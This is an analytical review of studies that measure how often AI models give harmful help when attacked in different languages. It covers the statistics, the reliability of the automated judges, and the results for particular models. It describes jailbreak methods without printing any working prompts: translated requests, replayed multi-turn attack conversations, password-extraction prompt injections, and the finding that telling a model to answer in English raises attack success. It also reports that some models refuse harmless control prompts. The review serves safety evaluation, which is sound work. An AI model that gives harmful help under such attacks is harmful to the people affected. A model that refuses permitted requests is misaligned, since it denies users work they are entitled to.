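Different values of γ and τ can predict exactly the same answers. If every prompt is half a unit harder in Swahili than in English, γ could be 0.5 and every τ zero, or γ could be zero and every τ 0.5. Strobl, Kopf and colleagues (2021), in *Anchor Point Selection*, trace this kind of problem to the scale, which has no natural zero. To compare two groups, the analyst has to fix some points on it.

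Anchor prompts serve as the fixed points. The analyst assumes that translation shifts them only by γ, the language's general effect on prompts. The shift in the anchors therefore gives γ, and any further shift in another prompt is that prompt's τ.

Zhang and colleagues chose 40 anchors from MultiJail's 315 prompts. They first dropped prompts that almost always or almost never got safe answers, then kept those whose behaviour changed least between English and the other languages. They also assumed that most of the remaining gaps were close to zero and a few were large. A stricter standard method had left them with no anchors.

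As Strobl and colleagues point out, nobody can check in real data whether the anchors are sound. Zhang and colleagues tested their method on simulated data instead. When half of the prompts had gaps that went equally in both directions, 4% of the chosen anchors were bad. When half had gaps that all made prompts harder, 60% were bad, which is worse than choosing at random. In simulations based on the gaps they had estimated from the real data, between 2.5% and 27% were bad.

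Anchors also can't separate γ from δ. If all models are less safe in Swahili, the formula can represent this either as Swahili being a harder language or as every model being weaker in it, and choosing between the two requires a further assumption.

Results from maths and general knowledge tests cast some doubt on the assumptions about prompts. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) fitted a separate item response model for each language to the test results of just over 100 open language models. On a scale where 1 means that all languages rank the questions identically, agreement on the maths questions was 0.54 for difficulty but only about 0.19 for discrimination, the parameter (α) that Zhang and colleagues keep the same for each prompt in all ten languages. Dhar and colleagues also found that 48% of the maths questions and 32% of the knowledge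 questions became significantly easier or harder than in English, beyond the language's overall effect. If jailbreak prompts shift as often, it will be hard to find prompts stable enough to serve as anchors.

### Ten answers to every prompt

Models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. To measure the effect on refusals, Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four small open models 876 harmful English prompts and collected 20 answers to each, at temperatures from 0 to 1. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got more than one label (refusal, partial help or full help). Even at temperature 0, which should remove the randomness, 5% to 12% still got more than one label because of rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistent labeling by the judge.

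For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer's label matched the label from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends one answer per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, more than three at higher ones, and ten when combining temperatures.

Zhang and colleagues also chose ten answers per prompt, after a simulation in which all models differed along a single scale of safety. That scale accounted for only 24% of the variation in the results with one answer per prompt, 73% with ten and over 85% with thirty.

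The study covered 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. Most were smaller, cheaper models, such as GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each ran at up to four sampling settings, with temperatures from 0.4 to 1.3, which gave 61 model configurations. Every configuration answered each of the 315 prompts ten times in each of the ten languages, for a total of 1.9 million answers.

In the low-resource languages Javanese, Bengali and Swahili, the same configuration more often gave both safe and harmful answers to the same prompt. Larsen's advice is based on English prompts, so a tester working in these languages may need more answers than recommended.

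The 61 configurations can't be counted as independent test-takers, because two settings of the same model differed in θ by only 0.04 on average, while different models with similar attack success rates differed by 0.47. The effective sample is therefore closer to 16, which is small for this method. For human tests, *Item response theory modelling of the trait emotional intelligence questionnaire-short form* cites recommendations of about 100 people for a Rasch model to 500 or more for more complex models. Collecting ten answers per prompt makes each language model's result more precise but doesn't increase the number of models. The gaps that Zhang and colleagues estimated from separate batches of answers correlated at 0.89, but all the batches came from the same models.

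### How they checked the judge

GPT-5.2 scored each answer from 5, for a clear refusal, to 1, for step-by-step help. Zhang and colleagues counted 4 and 5 as safe and 1 to 3 as harmful. They treated a score of 0, for irrelevant or incoherent answers, as missing data.

Surprisingly few of the answers (0.7%) were invalid or missing, given that models in TukaBench deflected about a fifth of prompts in African languages. The scoring may partly explain the difference. A score of 4 covers answers that offer only general information, so the judge may have scored many vague deflections as safe.

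Two of the paper's authors compared the judge's labels with their own on 300 answers, 30 in each language. Native speakers evaluated the Chinese, Thai and Bengali answers, and Google Translate was used for the other languages. Human labels matched the judge's 93% to 97% of the time, with a kappa of 0.80 to 0.83. Average kappa was 0.96 in English, 0.74 in Javanese and 0.73 in Bengali. It was 1.00 in Swahili, but that isn't strong evidence because there were only 30 answers and probably few of them were harmful.

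Zhang and colleagues also had two other judges label 9,450 answers from three models. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the attack success rate rose from 28.8% to 32.7% for the least safe Grok configuration and from 6.6% to 9.7% for GPT-4o-mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro's labels were closer to GPT-5.2's.

### Where the gaps were

A single θ makes sense only if models that are safe on one topic tend to be safe on others, which was true on MultiJail. The largest gaps between languages occurred on particular prompts. Language and type of harm together explained only 8% of the variation in τ.

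Translation quality explained even less of the variance in τ, about 1% (a correlation of about −0.10). The automatic measures of translation quality are unreliable, which could hide a stronger relationship, but native speakers' ratings in three languages correlated even more weakly with τ.

Severe mistranslations were rare but produced some of the largest gaps. Six of the 50 largest gaps in the three audited languages came from badly translated prompts, compared with about two expected by chance. One was the Bengali request to "warm a car", which had a τ of 8.2. More than half of the answers to this harmless request counted as harmful. The judge's scale has no score for a helpful answer to a harmless request, so a large τ can reflect bad labels as well as weak safeguards.

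The same request also had a τ above 5 in Italian, Vietnamese, Korean, Javanese, Thai and Swahili. Perhaps several translators softened it. The English version may also be unusually easy to refuse. Because τ is measured from English, the request would then appear to have a gap in every other language. When Zhang and colleagues used other languages as the reference, any two lists of the 100 largest gaps shared about 55 entries.

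The hot-wiring request also distorts a broader finding. Zhang and colleagues report that the largest gaps cluster in physical harms, with theft at the top. Among the 100 largest gaps, the 18 for theft average 4.02. Without the seven largest gaps for the hot-wiring request, the theft average would be about 2.1, slightly below the average for discrimination, which they contrast with physical harms. The average for weapons, 2.70, still fits their description.

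### Predicting answers in a new language

Zhang and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to nine of the ten languages and predicting whether answers in the tenth were safe, leaving out each language in turn. The average AUC was 0.875, where AUC is the chance that a random safe answer had a higher predicted probability of being safe than a random harmful one.

The gaps contributed nothing to this result, because nobody can estimate τ for a language without data from it. The version without τ also scored 0.875. A much simpler prediction, using only each model's average safety rate, scored 0.701. Most of the improvement over that simpler prediction probably comes from knowing which prompts are hard, since prompts that are hard in nine languages tend to be hard in the tenth. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare their formula with a simple average for each prompt across the other languages,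 which might have done nearly as well.

AUC also measures only the order of the predictions. A model could rank every Swahili answer correctly and still greatly misestimate Swahili's overall attack success rate.

When Zhang and colleagues left out random answers instead of a whole language, including the gaps (τ) raised the AUC from 0.887 to 0.939. When they left out a whole family of models, the formula had an AUC of 0.834, compared with 0.863 for looking up how often other models answered the same prompt safely in the same language.

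### Models that were least safe in English

Twenty-two of the 61 configurations had their highest attack success rate in English. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. English was also the least safe language when Zhang and colleagues pooled all the configurations.

Sixteen of the 22 configurations are four closely related Grok models, each at four settings, so the pattern is less broad than the count suggests. In a check with one setting per model, English was the worst language for six of 16 models. Given the full results, these must be the four Grok models, DeepSeek and one Claude model. If language made no difference, English would still be the worst of the ten languages for about one model in ten, so two of the 12 models outside the Grok family is close to what chance would produce. DeepSeek's overall attack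 success rate was about 3%, or roughly 95 harmful answers out of 3,150 in an average language. Since each prompt has ten answers, a few prompts could decide which language looks worst for DeepSeek.

The Grok result is much larger. To see whether Grok only looked safer in low-resource languages because it hadn't understood the prompts, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini look for signs of incomprehension:

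| Language | Grok's attack success rate | Answers showing incomprehension | Attack success rate without them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 22.0% | 0.6% | 22.3% |
| Javanese | 15.4% | 4.0% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 14.7% | 1.8% | 15.0% |
| Bengali | 12.3% | 0.7% | 12.5% |

The check catches only obvious failures to understand, such as an answer that asks for a translation. Any refusal counted as genuine, even if the model hadn't understood the whole prompt. But misunderstanding would have to be very common to explain the whole difference from English. If Grok were as unsafe in another language as in English whenever it understood a prompt, and always safe when it didn't, it would have to misunderstand 44% of the prompts in Bengali, 33% in Swahili and 30% in Javanese.

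Errors by the judge are a more serious possibility. In TukaBench, Grok 4 also appeared safer in African languages than in English when an automated judge labelled its answers, but native speakers labelled about twice as many of them harmful as the judge did. Zhang and colleagues read 300 pairs of answers from configurations that did worst in English and agreed with their own judge's labels. They say the formula confirms a real weakness in Grok, but it can't show whether the labels are right because it takes them as given.

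Another explanation is that a model interprets a request correctly but writes less useful answers in a language it handles poorly. *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a test of jailbreaks that use persuasion in Indian languages, provides some evidence for this. With Punjabi prompts about illegal activities, the attack success rate rose from 69% to 82% when the model was told to answer in English. Giving Grok the Bengali prompts with the same instruction would show whether its apparent safety in Bengali depends on the language of the answer.

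Translation may also have weakened MultiJail's prompts, which were originally in English. Zhang and colleagues reply that unfamiliar translated text should make models less safe outside English, the opposite of what they saw. But this doesn't address the concern, because weakened prompts would make models look safer. Their better argument is that all models received the same prompts, yet only some families did worst in English. Even so, weakened prompts would matter most for a model like Grok, which answers many harmful prompts in English, and hardly at all for one that refuses nearly everything.

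Zhang and colleagues then repeated the test on XSafety, with 53 configurations and one answer per prompt. Again, 22 were least safe in English, but eight Grok configurations had dropped out of this group and eight GPT configurations had joined it. The reversal therefore extends beyond Grok and MultiJail, but which models show it depends heavily on the prompts.

They describe XSafety as written in English too, which is mostly wrong. According to *All Languages Matter*, the paper that introduced XSafety, 13 of the 14 categories come from a Chinese dataset, so most of the English prompts are translations. English authorship can't explain a reversal on those prompts, but it might explain why half of the Grok configurations did worst in English only on MultiJail.

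Earlier results on XSafety showed the opposite. In 2023, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of the English prompts and an average of 15.9% in the other languages. Marx and Dunaiski also found English the safest language for every model they tested on single MultiJail prompts, including DeepSeek. However, their filtered set was small, and the differences in harmful answers between languages weren't statistically significant.

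Grok was probably less safe in English than in the low-resource languages on MultiJail, but the size of the difference is uncertain. The evidence that this pattern is common among other models is weak.

### Simpler methods for small tests

A small assessment seldom needs a statistical model with six kinds of parameter. If only one language model is tested, the tester can't tell whether a prompt is unusually hard in Swahili or the model happens to handle that prompt badly. Testing a few models helps only a little. Item response theory becomes worthwhile when a tester has dozens of distinct language models, the same prompts in every language, and a reason to look for problems with individual prompts.

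To compare one model in two languages, a paired test such as McNemar's is enough:

z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c)

Here b is the number of prompts that got harmful answers only in the other language, and c is the number that got them only in English. In the earlier invented example, b is 24 and c is 4, so z is 3.8, well above the 1.96 needed for significance. If the tester collected several answers to each prompt, they can use the most common label among them.

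When few prompts change outcome, the version of the test can determine whether the result is significant. If b is 7 and c is 1, the formula above gives a p-value of 0.034, while the exact version gives 0.070, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions in thousands of scenarios and found the exact one too cautious. They recommend the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split in each direction and gives 0.039 here.

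For several models and languages, a mixed-effects regression does much of the same work as item response theory:

log-odds of a safe answer = model + language + model × language + prompt

The log-odds are ln(P ÷ (1 − P)), where P is the probability of a safe answer. Like δ, the third term allows a model to be especially weak in one language. Without that term, the regression is the Rasch model in another form. The regression treats the prompts as a sample from a larger population, so one set of unusually hard prompts is less likely to mislead. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) describes regressions of this kind for the US standards agency NIST. Such regressions can also separate variation between prompts from inconsistency in repeated answers to the same prompt, which is useful if low-resource languages get less consistent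 answers.

Neither method finds faulty prompts by itself. To find them, a tester can list the prompts that a model refused in English but answered harmfully in another language, and ask a native speaker to read them. The request to warm a car would have been easy to spot on such a list.

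## What tests of newer models have found

Many models still give harmful help more often when a request is in a low-resource language, but the size of the difference varies widely between models and tests. Some recent tests find almost no difference, and a few find more harmful answers in English. Many of these papers appeared a year or more after the models they cover, so recent tests often cover older models.

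### Single prompts in four African languages

In a May 2026 paper, Marx and Dunaiski tested seven commercial models in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-3-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave quite differently.

With single translated prompts, only DeepSeek gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, at 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation alone no longer gets past the safeguards. The evidence that translation has become less effective is stronger for Zulu than for Swahili. GPT-4 complied with 53% of Zulu prompts in 2023, though those were different prompts and the labellers used a low threshold for harm. In Swahili, DeepSeek's 13.0% is higher than the 7.94% recorded for ChatGPT with plain MultiJail prompts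 in 2023.

They also conclude that language affected how often the models gave unrelated answers, but not how often they gave harmful ones. The p-value for harmful answers was 0.089, which isn't statistically significant. But all seven models gave harmful answers least often in English, so there is probably a small difference.

### Replaying conversations that had already worked

In a multi-turn jailbreak, the attacker works toward a harmful answer over several messages, each of which may look fairly harmless. Marx and Dunaiski took their jailbreaks from MHJ, a public collection of conversations in which people had gotten harmful answers from a model. Fifty-five of these conversations passed their translation filter, and they sent the messages from each one to every model in order, regardless of how the model replied. In a second experiment, human testers held the conversations themselves.

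| Language | Replayed conversations: lowest and highest model | Replayed conversations: average | Human testers: average | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 52.7%, 83.6% | 72.7% | 88.1% | 15.3 points |
| Afrikaans | 60.0%, 78.2% | 69.4% | 89.4% | 20.0 points |
| Swahili | 41.8%, 70.9% | 62.3% | 63.3% | 1.0 point |
| Zulu | 21.8%, 58.2% | 49.1% | 61.7% | 12.7 points |
| Xhosa | 21.8%, 58.2% | 45.7% | 58.0% | 12.3 points |

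On average, the replayed conversations were less successful when translated. Claude 3.5 Haiku was an exception, with a success rate of 60.0% in Afrikaans and 52.7% in English, but the difference was only four conversations.

The high rates don't show how often multi-turn attacks work in general, because every conversation in MHJ had already succeeded against some model. That selection also favours English, because the conversations had succeeded in English. The single prompts were different requests and weren't selected for success, so the experiment can't show how much of the rise from under 10% to over 50% came from using several messages.

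### Does translation quality decide the outcome?

Xhosa and Zulu had the lowest jailbreak rates and the most unrelated or garbled answers. Marx and Dunaiski attribute this to poor machine translation rather than stronger safeguards, and call translation quality "the critical factor" in low-resource languages.

Translation scores and jailbreak success had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92. Correlations that high are hard to get from individual successes and failures, so they probably compare averages for the four languages. With only four points, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Translation quality also tends to be higher for languages the models know better. Afrikaans, which had the best translations, is closely related to Dutch, so the models may simply have understood it better.

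Marx and Dunaiski also ran an experiment with human testers, recruiting three native speakers for each language except Swahili, which had one. Each tester corrected the machine translation of the opening message, then continued the conversation for up to ten messages, adapting to the model's replies. The success rate rose by 12.3 points in Xhosa and 12.7 in Zulu, which Marx and Dunaiski say confirms that poor translation had lowered the earlier rates.

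But the rate rose by 15.3 points in English, where the testers had nothing to translate. That gain most likely came from being able to respond to the model's answers. The Xhosa and Zulu testers could do this too, and it might explain their whole improvement.

With native speakers, the gap with English grew from 27 to 30 points for Xhosa and from 24 to 26 for Zulu, even though the English rate had less room to rise. This suggests that bad translation was not the main obstacle, since native speakers should otherwise have narrowed the gap. The largest improvement was in Afrikaans, where the machine translations had been best.

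The success rates for replayed conversations and human testers aren't strictly comparable. The averages for replayed conversations cover all seven models, but the human testers used only GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok. The testers also judged the success of their own conversations. Their success rates ranged from 37% to 74% in Xhosa and from 29% to 79% in Zulu, so in both languages at least one native speaker did worse than the machine translations.

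The paper's conclusion gives much larger gains, 28.6% for Xhosa and 30.6% for Zulu. These figures appear to come from the most successful tester in each language. The conclusion's overall average matches an appendix table that, for Xhosa and Zulu, includes only those testers' results.

Translation quality surely matters to some extent, because a model can't act on a request whose meaning is lost in translation. A tester could measure how much it matters by having professionals translate the same 55 conversations, then replaying the translations, without adaptation, to the same seven models.

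### Twelve South Asian languages

*IndicSafe*, by Pattnayak and Chowdhuri of Oracle, avoids machine translation. Researchers wrote 500 English prompts about caste, religion, politics, health and other subjects that are sensitive in South Asia, and native speakers translated them into 12 languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Odia and Nepali. Reviewers checked 720 of the 6,000 translations and replaced 28, or about 4%. If the unchecked translations have the same error rate, about 200 of them are faulty.

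Ten models answered every prompt, and GPT-4o labelled the 60,000 answers. These are the results for five of the models, averaged over all 12 languages:

| Model | Safe | Unsafe | Refusal | Ambiguous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok-3 | 83.7% | 1.0% | 12.4% | 3.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4% | 2.6% | 27.1% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 58.5% | 20.7% | 16.1% | 4.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 12.9% | 45.5% | 35.3% | 6.4% |
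| Qwen1.5 7B | 4.6% | 49.5% | 16.0% | 30.0% |

The unsafe rate differs from an attack success rate because a quarter of the prompts are harmless controls, which lowers it. The judge's instructions also count factually incorrect answers as unsafe, which raises it, especially for small models that are weak in Odia or Punjabi. This may partly explain the very high rates for Mistral 7B and Qwen1.5 7B. Some models also refused many of the harmless controls. Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of them in Punjabi, and the much newer Llama 4 refused 23.2% in Telugu.

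The paper's best-known figure is that only 12.8% of prompts got the same label in every language. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri describe this as a different safety judgment in nearly 90% of cases when the language changes. That makes the models sound more erratic than they were, because one differing label among twelve counts as disagreement. If a model gave its usual label to a prompt 84% of the time, independently in each language, all twelve labels would match only about 12% of the time (0.84^12).

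The labels also overlap, because the judge could call an appropriate refusal either "safe" or "refusal". The same refusal in two languages could therefore count as a disagreement. The paper reports consistency between languages of 58.0% for Mistral 7B and 84.8% for Grok-3, on what seems to be a looser measure.

The languages differed mainly in how often answers were unclear or refusals. Odia, Kannada and Punjabi had more of both, while Hindi and Marathi had more safe answers. Some answers may have been unclear because the test cut every answer off at 200 tokens (word fragments). Many models break Indian scripts into more tokens than English, so an answer in Odia may stop after a few sentences, and the judge labelled some unfinished answers ambiguous. The limit could also have cut answers off before they reached any harmful details.

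All 60,000 answers were to prompts in the 12 South Asian languages, so the rates can't show whether the models were less safe than in English. The paper does open with an example that includes English, a question about whether one caste is superior. The question was labelled unsafe in English and Hindi but safe or ambiguous in Odia, Telugu and Punjabi, and Pattnayak and Chowdhuri infer that users can get around safety controls by switching languages. But the labels describe the models' answers, so the example, taken literally, means that the answers were less safe in English and Hindi.

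The human audit is more reassuring than the one in TukaBench. Eighteen bilingual annotators labelled 3,000 of the answers. The judge, GPT-4o, agreed with them almost as closely as they agreed with each other in most languages. Its kappa ranged from 0.57 in Nepali to 0.69 in Hindi, compared with 0.67 between annotators. In a separate review of 400 answers, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found 33 unsafe answers labelled safe and 15 harmless ones labelled unsafe. If that sample is typical, the overall unsafe rate of 18.7% is 4 or 5 points too low.

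### The joint government test

The joint exercise by government AI safety institutes included English. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first reported on it in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (February 2025). Vij and colleagues published the full report almost a year later, so the two models tested, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, were already old.

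The full set had 699 prompts, some of them harmless, on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. Singapore's institute ran the models in all ten languages, and the participating bodies labelled the answers acceptable or unacceptable. Where a person disagreed with the automated judge, the person's label overrode the judge's.

The report doesn't reveal which model got which results. One gave acceptable answers an average of 85.1% of the time across languages, and the other 73.7%. Scores were slightly lower in most languages than in English, but all were within about 10 to 15 points of it, and French was within about 1 point. On privacy, English scored about 8 points below the best-scoring language for one model and about 14 points below for the other.

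The jailbreaking prompts produced much larger gaps. Japan's institute reported that these attacks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. For the other model, the rates were 33% and 23%. Japanese is a high-resource language, so a shortage of training text is unlikely to explain the gaps.

These attacks also test something different from the harmful requests in MultiJail. They were prompt injections, which give the model a rule, such as keeping a password secret, followed by text meant to make it break that rule. Some rules protect nothing dangerous, so a model can fail without giving harmful help. Vij and colleagues also put the rule and the attack in a single message, which makes it less clear which instruction the model should follow. A developer would normally set the rule separately.

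The models also often replied in a different language from the prompt. One of them answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English. One model replied to Cantonese prompts entirely in English half the time, and both often replied to them in Mandarin. The scores therefore measure how the models handled Telugu and Cantonese prompts much better than they measure how safely the models write in those languages. Some of the Telugu answers counted as acceptable only because they were unreadable or irrelevant.

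### Where people and the judge disagreed

The Japanese results show what the judge got wrong. This table compares its labels with human ones for the 400 Japanese answers from each model that didn't involve prompt injection or the small Japanese privacy set:

| Label | First model: judge | First model: people | Second model: judge | Second model: people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | 67 | 152 | 150 | 224 |
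| Acceptable, not a refusal | 292 | 167 | 239 | 146 |
| Unacceptable | 41 | 81 | 11 | 30 |

The judge missed 40 of the 81 answers from the first model that annotators found unacceptable, and 19 of the 30 from the second. Every answer it marked unacceptable was also unacceptable to the annotators. The true disagreement may have been larger, because the annotators could see the judge's labels and which model had written each answer.

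The judge also missed many Japanese refusals. In Farsi, it usually recognised a refusal only if it came at the start of the answer. In Swahili, by contrast, the judge labelled significantly more answers as refusals than Kenyan annotators did. In TukaBench, a different judge also found too many refusals in African languages. A single correction for all languages would therefore make some of the scores less accurate.

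The headline disagreement rates can also be misleading. The report gives 8.3% for French, but the French team found that people and the judge agreed on whether an answer was acceptable 97% of the time. Most of the disagreement was about whether an answer counted as a refusal, which matters much less than failing to spot a harmful answer.

Australia and Japan reran some of the tests themselves, but Kenya only labelled and analysed the Swahili answers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classifies Kenya's part as "extractive collaboration" because Kenya had no documented say in choosing the models or measures and no right to repeat the test. A repeat would have been useful because the two models' Swahili results differed by up to 31 points in some categories and each language's results came from a single run.

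### What Anthropic reports by language

Developers can test models before release and with far more prompts than most academics can afford. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes single-turn tests of harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The two names refer to the same model with different safeguards.

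The model avoided helping with 94.67% of the harmful requests when tested through the API, which software developers use to reach it directly. The rate was 99.53% in Anthropic's own app, where the model also receives standing instructions about safety. Anthropic says its grading is deliberately strict, and that in many of the failures the model discouraged drug use but included practical details. Academic testers usually use an API, so they may see more harmful answers than app users do.

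Anthropic pools the seven languages into one rate, which could hide a serious weakness in any of them. If the prompts were evenly divided among the languages and all the harmful answers were in one language, the rate for that language would be 7 × 5.33% = 37% through the API, or about 3% in the app. Such an extreme split is unlikely, but the published figures don't rule it out.

None of the seven languages is low-resource by share of Common Crawl, and the card doesn't name the languages used in the multi-turn tests. It does report the model's general knowledge in 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, with an average accuracy of 94.0%. Anthropic can evidently test in these languages, and a model this accurate in them may be able to give useful help with harmful requests. The model refused none of the benign requests through the API and 0.34% in the app, but these figures are also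 only averages over the seven languages.

### Why the studies disagree

This table sets the main studies side by side, with one from 2023 for comparison:

| Study | Published | Models | Languages | Prompts | Turns | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deng and colleagues | 2023 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | English and 9 others | English prompts, human translation | Single | Share of harmful answers |
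| Vij and colleagues | January 2026 | 2 open models from 2024 | English and 9 others | Existing test sets, machine and human translation | Single | Share of acceptable answers |
| Marx and Dunaiski | May 2026 | 7 from 2024 and early 2025 | English and 4 African | English prompts, filtered machine translation | Both | Share of harmful answers |
| *IndicSafe* | 2026 | 10, up to Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 | 12 South Asian | New prompts on South Asian topics, human translation | Single | Safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous |
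| Akinode and colleagues (TukaBench) | 2026 | 16, from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 3.1 Pro | English and 7 African | Translated, adapted and new prompts | Single | Refused, jailbroken or deflected |
| Migone | 2026 | 10 widely deployed | English and 78 low-resource | Machine translation | Single | Bypass rate |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2026 | 16, mostly smaller models | English and 9 others | MultiJail | Single | Share of safe answers, item response model |
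| Anthropic | September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and earlier Claude models | English and 6 others | Anthropic's own | Single | Pooled share of harmless answers |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the testers chose their prompts. Migone's bypass rate starts from prompts that a model answered safely in English, so translation can only make the answers less safe. The conversations that Marx and Dunaiski replayed had all succeeded in English, so translation had far more room to lower the success rate than to raise it. Because models don't always respond to the same prompt in the same way, the two designs would tend to produce opposite results even if language made no difference.

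The same limit applies to any attack that already works well in English, such as the jailbreak text that Deng and colleagues used on ChatGPT. Translation matters most when a model refuses nearly every harmful request in English but refuses less reliably in other languages.

"Low-resource" also covers languages that models handle very differently. Afrikaans and Xhosa are both below the 0.1% cut-off for Common Crawl, but the replayed conversations succeeded 69% of the time in Afrikaans and 46% in Xhosa. A study's average depends on which of these languages it includes. It also depends on how the study labels confused answers. In TukaBench, switching to African languages reduced refusals far more than it raised harmful answers, according to the judge.

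Even the ranking of models changes from test to test. Grok-3 had the lowest unsafe rate in *IndicSafe*, while Zhang and colleagues found Grok models among the least safe on MultiJail. The two tests may have covered different versions of Grok, and they also used different kinds of requests. *IndicSafe* has many questions about opinions and beliefs, which a model can answer safely by disagreeing, while MultiJail has more requests for practical help. Models also differ widely in their resistance to attacks that don't depend on the choice of language. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, puts the cost of finding a reliable jailbreak at $58 for Grok 4.5 and above $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

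In their review of 50 studies, Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that the multilingual safety gap persists. They are probably right that it hasn't closed, but they rely partly on old results, including the 2023 finding that attacks on GPT-4 succeeded 79% of the time. Some of the newer work they cite concerns a different kind of failure. In a 2025 study by Inuwa-Dutse, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b generated answers for Hausa speakers that described toxic local products as safe for people. Better refusals wouldn't fix that, because the dangerous advice came from a lack of knowledge.

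For plain requests, the newer evidence suggests a modest rise in harmful answers in many low-resource languages, with large exceptions such as Claude Haiku 4.5 in TukaBench. Automated labels may understate the rise, since native speakers in TukaBench found far more harmful answers than the automated judge did. None of these studies measures this rise for the newest models. Anthropic's tests cover Claude Fable 5.1 but no low-resource language, and the academic tests that include Yoruba or Zulu cover earlier models.
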